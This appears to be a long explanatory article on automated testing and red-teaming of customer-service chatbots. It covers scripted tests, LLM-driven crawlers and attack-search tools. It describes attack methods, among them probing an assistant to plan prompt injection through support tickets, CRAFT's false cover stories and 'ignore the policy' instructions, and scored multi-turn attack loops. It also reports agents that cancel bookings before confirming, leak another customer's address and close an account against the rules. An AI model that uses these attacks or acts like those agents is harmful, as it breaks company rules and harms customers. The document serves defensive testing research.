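Akamai argues that even harmless-looking answers help an attacker plan. If an answer shows that the assistant reads support tickets, for instance, an attacker could try putting a prompt injection in a ticket. The researchers call their figures a lower bound because an attacker who asked follow-up questions would probably learn more.

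That is a reasonable claim about how much these assistants would disclose, but the survey doesn't give a lower bound on how many of them an attacker could exploit. Customer-service chatbots are supposed to explain what they can do, so most of the 85% probably weren't robustness failures. Akamai also has a commercial interest in presenting the answers as a danger, because it sells a product called Firewall for AI, which the same article promotes as a way to detect this kind of probing.

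### Where a fixed script gets stuck

Sending the same messages everywhere makes chatbots easier to compare, because a difference in the replies can't come from a difference in the questions. The same is true of comparisons over time. Scarso and colleagues could see that Grok's scores had shifted within two weeks because they had used the same prompt both times. Fixed messages are also quick to produce, since no language model has to choose them. Rapisarda and colleagues generated a set of tests in a few seconds. After fixing a fault, a developer can resend the exact messages that exposed it, though if the replies vary, it may take several runs to tell whether the fault is gone.

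A script can also make limited use of a reply. Botium's *Technical Reference* describes a memory feature that can copy an order number from the chatbot's reply into a later message. The tester has to predict the sentence that will contain the number. Small differences in the reply matter too, because by default Botium copies everything up to the next space. From "Your name is John Doe" it would take only "John".

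Copying a number is different from deciding what to ask next. If an assistant in Akamai's survey had said it could change delivery addresses, a useful next question would have been whether it checks the customer's identity first. A fixed list includes that question only if someone thought of it beforehand. A tester can write a separate script for each reply they expect, but the number of scripts grows as quickly as the number of possible conversations.

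Requests for identification stop a general list even earlier. A script for one airline can include the customer number of a test account, but no single number will work on 170 websites. The list can still collect answers to general questions, but it can't test what a chatbot does after a customer identifies themselves.

Scripts also handle misunderstandings badly. Suppose the airline's chatbot responds to "The one to Boston, because I'm ill" with "Sorry, I didn't understand that." A customer would probably try again with something simpler, like "Cancel my Boston flight." If the tester has listed this fallback reply, Botium can recognise it and will mark the test as failed. If nothing checks the reply, the script sends its next message, "Yes".

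## How does a language model explore a chatbot it has never seen?

An LLM-driven crawler would detect the fallback reply and rephrase its request instead of sending "Yes", which helps within one conversation. But when the crawler first opens a chat window, it has no information about what the chatbot can do, which details the chatbot asks for or which requests it refuses. The crawler has to learn these things from its conversations, using each one to plan the next.

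### The exploration loop

Two research tools show how this works. TRACER (Task Recognition and Chatbot ExploreR) comes from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, and AgentEval is the tool that Lin and colleagues built to test simulated customer-service agents. Both go through roughly the same steps:

1. Read the traces of earlier sessions, or notes taken from them.
2. Choose an objective for the next session, such as finding out how to change a booking.
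3. Start a fresh session and pursue the objective, one message at a time, until it is met or the turns run out.
4. Save the trace and extract what it shows about the chatbot.
5. Return to step 1, unless the budget of sessions is used up.

A language model doesn't remember one call when it gets the next, so the program has to supply everything the model needs each time. AgentEval calls the model for four different jobs before it runs any tests:

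| Job | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a session | The traces collected so far | An objective, a strategy and a turn limit |
| Hold the conversation | The objective, the strategy and the conversation so far | The next message, or a decision to stop |
| Label the traces | All the traces | A short label for each message and each reply |
| Write tests | The traces and, for some tests, a map built from the labels | Tests to run later |

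Suppose that in the first session, the language model asks the airline's chatbot what it can do, and the chatbot mentions cancellations. In the second session, the model tries to cancel a flight, and the chatbot asks for a reason. In the third, the model can request the same cancellation with a different reason to see whether the answer changes.

The crawler stops when its budget runs out, whether or not it has found all of the chatbot's functions. Several sessions without anything new could mean that there are no more functions to find, or that the model keeps choosing similar objectives. The model also can't work out a valid customer number, so the tester still has to supply a test account for anything behind an identity check.

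### How TRACER learns what a chatbot does

*Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo et al., 2025) presents a method for modelling a deployed chatbot from conversations alone. A tool called *TRACER* implements the method, and its documentation describes the steps. TRACER reaches each chatbot platform through a connector, a small adapter that passes messages back and forth, rather than by operating a web page.

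Before exploring, TRACER sends a few deliberately confusing messages to learn which language the chatbot uses and what fallback reply it gives when it doesn't understand. If the chatbot gives this reply later, the model rephrases its message once, then changes the topic if it gets the same reply again. This keeps the crawler from spending a whole session on one misunderstanding, although two failed attempts still use a quarter of the default eight-turn limit.

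The method suits chatbots that give a stock answer to messages they don't understand. A chatbot that writes every reply with a language model may respond to each confusing message differently or guess at its meaning, so TRACER has no fixed sentence to recognise.

After each session, the model lists the functions it has seen, such as "cancel a booking" or "explain the baggage rules", and later sessions explore them further. By default, TRACER runs three sessions, or at most 24 turns, though the tester can ask for more. After the last session, the model reads all the conversations and decides whether the chatbot is transactional (it carries out tasks) or informational (it answers questions). It merges duplicate functions and looks for connections between the rest. For a transactional chatbot, it looks for steps that depend on each other, while for an informational one it normally treats the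 topics as independent.

TRACER's documentation uses a pizza chatbot as an example. A customer sees the menu, orders either a standard or a custom pizza, then orders drinks and receives a summary of the order. TRACER draws this as a graph, but the graph is partly the model's interpretation. If the pizza came before the drinks in every session, the graph could show that sequence as required even if the chatbot would also accept drinks first.

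Sotillo del Horno and colleagues report that the exploration modelled the chatbots accurately and that the resulting tests found existing errors. Clerissi and Micucci plan to check TRACER independently by comparing it with four other tools on 45 chatbots.

### Simulated customers for Sensei

TRACER mainly produces user profiles for Sensei, a program in which a language model plays the customer. Sensei's documentation, *User simulator for chatbot testing*, explains what a profile contains. For the airline, a profile might describe a customer with number 48213 who wants to cancel a flight to one of three cities and find out the refund amount. It would also include the chatbot's fallback reply, so that the simulated customer can recognise it and rephrase, and list the refund amount as a value to extract from the conversation.

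Goals can contain variables, and Sensei can run a conversation for each combination of their values. Three cities and three reasons for cancelling give nine conversations, while four variables with three values each give 3⁴ = 81. Sensei can reduce this number by pairwise testing, which ensures that every pair of values from different variables occurs together at least once. Nine conversations are enough to do that for the four variables. Pairwise testing is based on the idea that most faults depend on one or two values, so it may miss a fault that needs three particular values at once.

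The tester can also make the simulated customer misspell words, write long sentences, switch languages or change their mind halfway through. A conversation may end after a set number of turns or once the chatbot has dealt with every goal. In the second case, Sensei stops after 30 interactions by default, because a chatbot that invents irrelevant answers could otherwise keep the conversation going for a very long time.

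*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AgentEval, points out that human testers write the assertions that Sensei checks. TRACER therefore automates much of the work of inventing customers, but a person must still define what counts as a correct answer.

### How AgentEval plans its sessions

AgentEval divides the exploration between a planner, which decides what a session should find out, and a driver, which writes the customer's messages. The first four sessions are a warm-up with objectives that the researchers fixed in advance, so the planner doesn't call the language model for them:

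- One session asks what the agent can do and what information it needs.
- Two sessions each carry an ordinary task through to the end, because a trace that stops halfway would miss the final confirmation.
- One session repeats an earlier request, word for word or slightly rephrased, to see whether the agent asks for the same details and reaches the same outcome.

From the fifth session on, the planner reads the collected traces and picks behaviour that they don't yet cover well. AgentEval runs 12 sessions of at most six turns, for a maximum of 72 turns. The banking agent offers more services, so it gets 16 sessions of at most ten turns, for a maximum of 160. The warm-up made only a small difference. With it, the later tests covered about three percentage points more of the documented behaviour on three agents and three points less on the fourth.

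### Labelling the conversations

AgentEval next turns the traces into a map. The agent might ask for a "reservation code" in one session and a "booking reference" in another, so AgentEval can't compare the raw text. Instead, a language model reads all the sessions, draws up a shared vocabulary and gives every turn two labels. One describes the user action, such as providing a booking reference. The other describes the agent activity, which is the state the reply leaves the conversation in, such as `request_confirmation`.

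Replies that differ only in wording get the same label, but how broad to make the labels is a matter of judgement. If the model used one label for every refusal, the map would not distinguish "this fare doesn't allow cancellation" from "I can't find that customer number".

Two invented sessions with the airline's chatbot show how this works. In the first, a customer gives a customer number and asks to cancel a flight. The chatbot lists bookings to Boston, Chicago and Denver and asks which one to cancel and why. The customer chooses Boston, the chatbot asks for confirmation, and after a "yes" it reports the cancellation. In the second session, the customer chooses Chicago, but the chatbot refuses because of the fare rules. The customer then chooses Denver, and the session ends after the chatbot asks for confirmation.

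| Session and turn | User action | Agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Asks to cancel | `ask_which_booking` |
| 1.2 | Names a booking and a reason | `request_confirmation` |
| 1.3 | Confirms | `report_cancellation` |
| 2.1 | Asks to cancel | `ask_which_booking` |
| 2.2 | Names a booking and a reason | `explain_refusal` |
| 2.3 | Names another booking | `request_confirmation` |

### Building the workflow graph

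A workflow graph has the agent's activities as nodes and the observed moves between them as edges. Lin and colleagues write it as G = (V, E, S, T), where V is the set of nodes, E the set of edges, S the activities that opened a session and T those that ended one. For a labelled trace with agent activities a₁, …, aₘ and user actions u₁, …, uₘ, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add each activity aᵢ to V. If the node already exists, add one to its count.
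2. For each pair of neighbouring turns, add an edge from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁, or add one to that edge's count. Record the user action uᵢ₊₁ on the edge, since that message led to the next activity.
3. Add a₁ to S and aₘ to T.

No language model takes part in this stage, so the same labels always produce the same graph. The two airline sessions produce four nodes. `ask_which_booking` and `request_confirmation` each have a count of two, and the other two nodes have a count of one. There are also four edges, each with a count of one:

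| From | To | User action on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_which_booking` | `request_confirmation` | Names a booking and a reason |
| `ask_which_booking` | `explain_refusal` | Names a booking and a reason |
| `explain_refusal` | `request_confirmation` | Names another booking |
| `request_confirmation` | `report_cancellation` | Confirms |

Both sessions opened with `ask_which_booking`, so S contains only that activity. T contains `report_cancellation` and `request_confirmation`, where the second session happened to stop.

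The same user action leads from `ask_which_booking` to two different activities. This suggests the chatbot checked something the labels don't show, in this case the fare. A fork like this is a good place to look for a workflow boundary.

The graph also contains a path that appears in neither session, from `ask_which_booking` through `explain_refusal` and `request_confirmation` to `report_cancellation`. This path is harmless if the customer switches to the Denver flight after the refusal. But the labels don't include the destination, so the path would be the same if the chatbot cancelled the Chicago flight it had refused to cancel. The graph can help testers choose what to test, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot behaved correctly, and Lin and colleagues don't use it to judge that.

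Real graphs are larger but still rest on few observations. One graph of the airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions. The usual budget of twelve six-turn sessions allows at most 12 × 5 = 60 moves from one turn to the next. If that graph was built with this budget, at least 48 of its 54 transitions occurred only once. A single observation shows that a move is possible, but not how regularly the agent makes it.

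### From a node to a boundary test

For a boundary test, AgentEval picks a node, works out how to reach it, and changes one step there. For example, the tester could target `explain_refusal` by following the second session, where the customer asks to cancel a flight and then chooses Chicago. Instead of choosing another booking, as in that session, the customer would then say, "I understand, but yes, please cancel the Chicago flight anyway."

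A complete test also needs criteria that somebody can check in the conversation. In this test, the chatbot passes if it repeats that the fare rules forbid the cancellation, and fails if it cancels the flight or asks for confirmation to do so. The test needs only three turns, and one of AgentEval's own tests is even shorter. The customer gives a user ID and asks to see "the details of my reservation" without saying which one. The agent passes if it asks which reservation the customer means or offers to look them up, and fails if it shows the details of a booking without doing either.

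AgentEval has the language model write its own tests instead of using a fixed list of such tricks. It goes through the nodes a few at a time. For each group, the model reads the traces, a summary of the graph and the behaviour seen at those nodes, then writes tests that, for instance, skip a required step, leave a value incomplete or continue the conversation after the task has ended. AgentEval rejects a test that repeats an earlier one or cites traces unrelated to its node, and continues until it has 50 tests. Working through the nodes spreads the tests over the whole graph, and Lin and colleagues found that this covered more distinct boundaries than giving the model the traces alone.

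AgentEval also writes up to 50 functional tests directly from the traces, without using the graph. The tests repeat tasks that succeeded during exploration and reuse customer and booking numbers from the sessions, since the tester can't look up valid ones in the agent's database. They also treat any price or status the agent stated as correct, so errors in saved replies are a problem here, as in CTG.

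When AgentEval runs a test, a language model again plays the customer and adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies. If the airline added a question about the customer's date of birth, a Botium script would stop, but AgentEval could answer if it had the date and continue to the refusal. A separate model then judges the finished conversation.

### How much of the agents the tests reached

Lin and colleagues ran the whole process five times on each of four simulated agents. They had drawn up a list of documented behaviours for each agent, and a language model with access to the agent's source code, which AgentEval never sees, worked out which of them the functional tests covered. It also counted how many different boundaries the boundary tests covered. The table shows the averages:

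| Agent | Documented behaviours | Covered by functional tests | Distinct boundaries covered by at most 50 boundary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39 | 95% | 46.0 |
| Retail | 31 | 95% | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 30 | 87% | 38.8 |
| Banking | 45 | 72% | 42.4 |

The results are good for such a short exploration, at least on agents with clear, written procedures. Even with its larger budget, the banking exploration left about 13 of 45 documented behaviours untested. Its graphs had 95.8 activities on average, compared with 30.0 to 42.8 for the other agents, so 50 tests couldn't have targeted every activity.

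The boundary counts are harder to interpret because nobody has a complete list of the boundaries, so 46 could be nearly all of them or only a small part. The language model that did the counting may also have counted two similar boundaries separately. Lin and colleagues chose this model because it agreed well with a human expert on 26 functional tests for the airline agent, but they didn't check its boundary counts in the same way.

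### Faults that the tests found

A boundary test exposed the airline agent's unconfirmed $8,872 cancellation. The customer was going to withdraw the request in the next message, but the agent had already carried it out. The retail agent also cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation, and when the customer tried to withdraw the request, it said the cancellation couldn't be undone.

In another test, the customer asked the retail agent for somebody else's order and insisted it was their own. The agent refused, but its refusal revealed the owner's user ID and the city, state and ZIP code of the delivery address. A check only for refusals would have passed this conversation.

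The third case involved a credit-card account with a replacement card in the post. The bank's rules forbid closing an account at that point, but the agent closed it even though its own search had returned the rule. That search isn't visible in the chat window, so a tester would know only that the agent hadn't mentioned the replacement card.

Over all five repetitions, the researchers confirmed faults by hand in 43 runs of functional tests and 43 runs of boundary tests. Several runs may have hit the same fault, so there may be fewer than 86 different faults. Still, the results suggest that a crawler shouldn't spend all its effort on awkward customers. In one functional test, for example, a customer asked only to add data and know the price, but the telecom agent added the data and charged $4.00 before confirming that price.

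### Learning rules instead of activities

In their follow-up, Lin and colleagues identify a weakness in the graph. A node such as "processing an exchange" may involve several rules, so the language model has to guess which one to test and what the agent should do. They ran AgentEval again with different models, 24 exploratory sessions and without the 50-test limit. Depending on the agent, 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests checked for behaviour that was reasonable but that the agent's instructions, code and knowledge base didn't define. Most of these tests checked for good conversational habits, such as asking for a missing value. Some of the 38.8 to 46.0 boundaries in the first study are probably of this kind too.

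Their new tool, AdaT², still uses exploratory sessions but extracts rules from them instead of building a graph. When a chatbot refuses a request, it often explains why. A language model turns each explanation into a rule with one condition and the behaviour that should follow, for example that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. This relies on the chatbot being right most of the time. If an airline's chatbot always misstated a fare rule, AdaT² would learn the incorrect version.

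AdaT² then combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as an instruction to leave out a required detail. In one case, it combined a statement about refunds after a cabin change with the instruction to approve only part of a proposal. In the resulting test, the customer proposes moving two business-class flights to economy but then approves the change for only the first. The agent should refuse because the flights would end up in different classes.

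There are far too many combinations to try. The retail agent alone had 126 statements, which makes 126 × 91 = 11,466 pairs, and AdaT² tries at most 400. It first picks a statement whose text differs as much as possible from those it has already used in such tests. Then, on attempt i, it gives each instruction k a score and takes the highest:

f(k) = qᵢ(θₖ) · qᵢ(μₖ) · γ^mₖ

Here θₖ is the chance that the instruction makes sense for a statement, and μₖ is the expected reward of the resulting test. The function qᵢ gives an optimistic estimate of each, taken from the upper end of the range that the results so far allow. An instruction with few results has a wide range, which raises its estimates and makes AdaT² more likely to try it. The last factor discourages repetition by halving an instruction's score each time AdaT² uses it, since γ is 0.5 and mₖ counts the previous uses.

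Although AdaT² looks for faults, it gives a test the full reward when the agent passes, half when the result is unclear and nothing when the agent fails. Lin and colleagues assume that faults are rare, so a failed test is often a badly written one. AdaT² may therefore use an instruction less just as it starts to expose real faults. This doesn't seem to have ruined the results, since tests with instructions accounted for 10 of the 12 runs in which an expert confirmed a fault. But the learning may contribute little. AdaT² needed about 52 attempts on average to produce 50 tests. A version that never updated its estimates needed 2.7 more for the airline agent and one fewer for the retail agent.

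On every agent, AgentEval and AdaT² each tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the rule boundaries they covered. Testing both sides matters because a chatbot that refused every cancellation would pass any test where refusal is the correct response. To notice the fault, a tester also has to request a cancellation that the fare allows.

### Simulated customers are too easy to deal with

All these tools depend on a language model to play the customer, but language models don't behave much like real customers. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Madrid tool of the same name, compared simulated customers with real ones who had chatted with merchants' customer-service agents in a mobile app. The language model received a real customer's profile and the assistant's first message, then continued the conversation as that customer.

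Human annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same profile picked the real one in over 98% of cases when a general-purpose model had played the customer. The simulated customers wrote too neatly, gave too much information at once and cooperated too readily. They also made different decisions from real customers. In the test set, 51.24% of real customers left their contact details, which partly reflects how the researchers balanced the set. For simulated customers, the share ranged from 5.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

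Chen and colleagues then trained a small model on 8,040 real sessions. Learning to imitate customers' messages made the model sound fairly realistic, but was not enough to make it act like a real customer. Annotators picked the real conversation only 61.8% of the time, but just 12.2% of the simulated customers left their details. A second round of training rewarded the model for following the course of real conversations. After that, 50.5% of the simulated customers left their details, and annotators did no better than chance at picking the real conversation.

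These were sales conversations, and the study didn't measure how many chatbot faults unrealistic customers miss, but they could miss some. In an example session from Lin and colleagues, the customer's first message gives an identifier, asks for a list of bookings and requests a cancellation. A chatbot that fails to ask who the customer is would look normal in that conversation. Putting everything in one message would also hide a chatbot's failure to keep track of details given over several messages.

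A crawler that writes neatly could miss failures triggered by typos or vague references, such as "the other one" when there are three bookings. If it plays a cooperative customer who accepts the first refusal, it never tests whether the chatbot gives in to the third complaint. These gaps can carry over from exploration to testing. An activity that only an impatient customer would trigger never becomes a node in AgentEval's graph, so no test will target it.

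A tester can counter some of this with instructions. Sensei's simulated customers can misspell words and change their minds, and AgentEval's boundary tests have the customer withdraw or give incomplete details. The tester could also explore with a model trained on real customers, but that requires thousands of real conversations, which an outsider won't have. More realistic customers would mainly help find faults that ordinary people run into. Somebody trying to get a refund they aren't entitled to may write long, carefully prepared messages and keep pushing after every refusal, and a crawler has to search for those messages differently.

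## How does the crawler search for an attack?

A crawler searching for an attack keeps one harmful goal, such as getting the airline's chatbot to cancel a flight when the fare rules don't allow it. It may pursue that goal over many sessions, whereas a crawler exploring for coverage picks a new objective for each session. Security testers call the search for an attack red-teaming. The model that writes the messages is the attacker, and the chatbot is the target.

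### The attack loop

1. Choose a goal and write down what would count as success, for example that the chatbot reports cancelling the Chicago flight.
2. Choose an approach, such as disputing the rule or claiming an exception.
3. Send one message and read the reply.
4. Have a judge score how close the reply comes to the goal.
5. If the score rose, continue. If it didn't, revise the next message, back up to an earlier turn, or restart with another approach.
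6. Stop on success or when the budget runs out. Repeat a successful attack in fresh sessions to see how often it works.

An invented session with the airline's chatbot might go like this, with scores from 0 (a clear refusal) to 4 (the goal):

| Turn | What the customer does | What the chatbot does | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to cancel the Chicago flight | Refuses because of the fare | 0 | Revise |
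| 2 | Disputes the refusal | Offers to look for an exception | 2 | Continue |
| 3 | Gives a reason without any proof | Refuses again and ends the discussion | 0 | Back up to turn 2 |

Exploration provides the facts that the attacker needs to plan this:

| What exploration found | How the attacker uses it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can cancel bookings and issue refunds | As goals worth pursuing |
| Some fares don't allow cancellation | As the rule to get around |
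| The chatbot asks for a reason | As a detail to vary |
| The chatbot refuses to cancel the Chicago flight | As a starting point that the attacker knows how to reach |

Some of these facts are easy to collect, since most of the assistants in Akamai's survey described their capabilities when asked. Without these facts, the attacker could use its whole budget demanding a refund from a chatbot with no refund tool, and the tester might conclude that the chatbot was secure. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of 2,024 attack tasks and 828 legitimate ones for a simulated shop's agent, guards against this mistake. Every attack has at least one legitimate counterpart, and every tool that an attack targets also appears in a legitimate task, so an agent doesn't look safe merely because it can't use the tool.

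### From a list of attacks to a model that runs them

PortSwigger's *AI Prompt Fuzzer* switched from using a script to using a language model over three versions. Mohamed Idris, an outside developer, wrote it as an extension for Burp, PortSwigger's program for testing website security.

| Version | Who writes the attacks | What checks the replies | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, in advance | Keyword matching | The order of the list |
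| 2 | A person, in advance | Keyword matching or a language model | The order of the list |
| 3, in "AI vs AI" mode | A language model | A language model | A language model |

In the scripted versions, each prepared attack asks the chatbot to answer with a particular phrase, and the tool flags replies that contain it. A refusal that quotes the phrase would match too, so the tester can require the phrase to appear several times. Version 3, from September 2025, keeps the scripted method as an option. Its AI mode uses more of the credits that Burp charges for its language model, and PortSwigger gives no success rates to show whether it is worth the extra cost.

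The extension inserts its attacks into web requests instead of typing them into the chat window. The tester marks where in the request the attack should go, for example in the stored conversation history that Kaya and colleagues found unprotected in eight chatbot plugins.

### What steering the conversation adds

In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by reading the target's replies. The IBM researchers used four language models without any special training: two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model tried to get a copy of itself to answer 100 harmful questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored every reply from 1, for declining, to 5, for doing exactly what the attacker wanted. The table shows the average of each attempt's highest score.

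| Tactic | Messages to the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the harmful question once | 1 | 1.07 |
| Ask it, then repeat a fixed complaint about the answer | 5 | 1.23 |
| Ask it, then let the attacker model continue | 5 | 1.52 |
| Let the attacker model start with something else and hide the goal | 5 | 1.74 |
| Restart after every message, with the attacker model reading the earlier replies | 5 | 1.84 |
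| Hide the goal, try five messages at each turn and keep the most harmful result | 25 | 2.07 |

The fairest comparison is among the four tactics that send five messages. Of these, the scripted fixed complaint did worse than the three in which a model wrote the messages. The single question had only one chance to get a high score, so some of the improvement over its 1.07 comes from trying more often.

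An average near 2 could come from cautious answers throughout or from many refusals and a few complete successes. Scores also varied widely by target, with the 25-message tactic averaging 3.12 against Mixtral but only 1.46 against the smaller Llama 2.

That tactic also has a scoring advantage. The same judge picks the best result at each turn and gives the final score, so the tactic favours replies that the judge overrates. The tactic beat the others on three of the four models, but its lead over simply hiding the goal was statistically significant only on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

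The search would take even longer on a chat interface. The researchers supplied the conversation history themselves, so they could send five alternatives from the same point. A crawler can't return to an earlier point in a chat. If it starts a new session for every alternative and repeats the earlier messages, it needs 5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 75 messages instead of 25. Jarin and colleagues' crawler took 22 seconds per turn. At that speed, 75 messages take about 27 minutes for one goal, compared with under two minutes for a five-message conversation.

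Kour and colleagues found that additional turns helped little after the third or fourth, but they were testing bare models with harmful questions. An attack on the airline's chatbot may need three turns just to reach the refusal, so a four-turn limit would leave only one turn to try to overcome it.

### What the attacker knows about the rules

A second IBM study gave the attacker a company's rulebook. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a system called CRAFT to make simulated customer-service agents break their own policy. It divides the work between four components:

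- One picks out the rules that apply to the request.
- One plans a false story that would make the request look legitimate.
- One lists true facts that the customer shouldn't mention.
- One holds the conversation and adapts to the replies.

The airline test had 20 requests that the policy forbids, and the researchers ran each four times, with up to 30 turns per conversation. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the results were:

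| Attack | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% |
| Instructions to ignore the policy | 47.5% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% |
| An ordinary simulated customer | 42.5% |
| A well-known general-purpose jailbreak | 35.0% |

The ordinary customer, who asked for the forbidden action without any tricks, got it in 34 of 80 runs (42.5%), while CRAFT got it in 56 (70%). Most of CRAFT's advantage came from the planned story. Its success rate fell to 46.6% without that component and to 55.0% without the one that picks out the rules. Removing the list of facts to avoid made almost no difference.

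A real attacker can try again after a failure. If c of n runs succeed, the chance that k runs picked at random include at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a request that succeeds in two of its four runs, this gives 50% for one attempt and 1 − 1/6 = 83% for two. Over all four attempts, CRAFT succeeded at least once on 17 of the 20 requests, and the ordinary customer on 12.

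Defences also worked less well against repeated attempts. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply helped more than the other defences Nakash and colleagues tried, but CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of requests within four attempts, averaged over five target models. A tester who makes only one attempt per goal could therefore overestimate how well a defence works.

The airline results don't hold for every kind of rule. For a shop's agent, the researchers added a rule requiring it to verify the customer's identity before sensitive actions. CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip this check in 3 of 120 runs (2.5%), but succeeded in 31.7% of runs against Qwen2.5. All the models in both IBM studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots companies use now.

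A black-box crawler would also have less information than CRAFT, which had the full policy and counted successes from the agent's tool calls. An airline may publish its fare rules, and a crawler can infer other rules from the chatbot's refusals, as AdaT² does. Nakash and colleagues leave attacks with partial or inferred knowledge of the policy to future work.

### What changes with access to the code

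*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) describes a tool that depends on even more inside information. It reads the target's source code, interviews its developer and searches the web for failures of similar systems. It uses this information to list suspected weaknesses for the developer to review, then tests each one in several conversations. The tool isn't black-box, so an outsider couldn't use it on the airline's chatbot.

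A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for better behaviour by the target. The tool uses the score s to adjust the difficulty d, which also runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. Each test i suggests a new difficulty:

qᵢ = dᵢ + 3 · (2σ((sᵢ − 5.5)/2) − 1)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so one test can move the difficulty by at most three points. The tool cuts off any result outside 1 to 10 and takes a weighted average of all the suggestions so far, with weights

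wᵢ = e^(−|sᵢ − 5.5|/3)

Scores near the middle count most. The designers consider very high or low scores less informative because they probably come from tests that were much too easy or too hard.

If the target scores 8 on the first test, the difficulty rises from 5.5 to about 7.2. If the target then scores 3, the second test on its own gives a difficulty of 5.5. The two scores are equally far from the middle, so they have equal weight, and the next difficulty is about 6.3.

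When the target fails a test, this tool makes the next one easier so that it can find the level of difficulty at which the target starts to fail. An attack search would instead continue the attack after a partial success. The tool's method is useful to a developer but won't necessarily find the most harmful failure.

Komoravolu and Mrini compared the tool with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and a program that writes Wikipedia-style articles. The tool took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone, which the tool didn't list as a weakness.

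The travel results give only weak support to the paper's claim that the tool found more diverse and more severe failures than the annotators did. The tool listed five weaknesses that no annotator mentioned, but the travel planner scored between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10 on four of them. The tool had tested more areas and mostly found that the planner handled them well.

The researchers also ran a version without code analysis and web search. On the weaknesses that annotators had also noticed, the variance of its scores was 7.15, compared with 3.23 for the full tool. It gave the article writer 8.5 for keeping track of the conversation, which four annotators had complained about, while the full tool gave 4.3. This suggests that inside information helps the tool choose suitable tests. But unlike a chat crawler, the reduced version didn't explore the target first, so the experiment doesn't show how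 far exploration could make up for the missing information.

### Searching for the wording of one message

An attacker can also keep the request short and search for a wording that makes the chatbot fail. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe each message by its features: what it asks for, its style, and any disturbances such as typos or missing words. For the airline, one message might be "cancel a booking, illness, polite, no typos" and another "change a date, work, slang, missing words". STELLAR then applies an evolutionary algorithm, which works much like breeding:

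1. Pick 20 random combinations of features.
2. Have a language model turn each combination into a message, send it, and have a judge score the reply.
3. Choose the combinations with the worst replies as parents.
4. Swap features between parents and change a few at random, for example "illness" for "work" or "slang" for "formal".
5. Test the new combinations, keep the most promising 20 and go back to step 3 until the time is up.

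The search can adapt even though the language model that writes the messages never reads a reply. The scores alone decide which features survive.

The researchers used STELLAR to test six language models for unsafe answers, and to test two in-car navigation assistants, one of them a BMW system. In the same amount of time, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures, and up to 4.3 times as many, as the other methods tested, which included trying random combinations. A BMW testing expert reviewed nine types of failure in the company's system and said that earlier testing had never found two of them. In one of those two, the assistant showed users technical information meant for developers.

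Many of the navigation failures would not help an attacker. The judge scored whether a reply was relevant, was direct and offered a next step, and these criteria were weighted so that a relevant answer could fail just for being too wordy.

STELLAR sends single messages, and Sorokin and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. A run needs about 1,000 messages, which would take 20 hours at Wang and colleagues' limit of 150 queries every three hours. A crawler could use the method on the airline's refusal by varying only the message that follows it, but it would have to replay the conversation up to that point for each variation.

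### Where the search goes wrong

The attacking model may refuse to attack. In the first IBM study, the smaller Llama 2 was the weakest attacker and the hardest target, while Mixtral was the strongest attacker and the easiest target. This would make sense if safety training made models reluctant to write attacks, but the study tested only four models, and Kour and colleagues don't report how often the attackers refused. CRAFT's results fit this pattern less well, since GPT-4o was the strongest attacker on average but three of the other four models were easier targets.

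A company can train a model specifically for attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) aims to train an attacker that accepts any goal, works on unfamiliar targets and produces varied attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewards an attacker during training whenever a judge model decides that an attack succeeded. If the judge mistakes failed attacks for successes, the attacker learns to produce more of them.

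The attacker can also drift from its goal. After several friendly turns, a model playing a customer might accept the refusal and ask about baggage instead. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses the term "benevolence bias" for the tendency of simulated users to cooperate too much. Kour and colleagues repeated the goal in the attacker's instructions at every turn, but neither IBM study seems to have measured how often the attacker drifted.

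Better evidence about repetition comes from *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than a million tests on five systems, using models such as GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. The original STELLAR found more failures than random testing in most of the 18 set-ups. On one navigation assistant running GPT-5, it found 209 failures in two hours, compared with 56 for random testing. But its failures tended to be alike. The researchers grouped similar failures, took an equal number from each method and counted how many groups these covered. On average, STELLAR covered 72% of the groups, compared with 78% for random testing.

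The gap was widest on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model tested for unsafe answers. STELLAR found 155 failures and random testing found only 21, but in samples of equal size, STELLAR's failures covered 25% of the groups and random testing's covered 54%. A developer who read the first twenty STELLAR reports would therefore see the same few problems repeatedly. STELLAR's full set of 155 may still cover more groups than the 21 from random testing.

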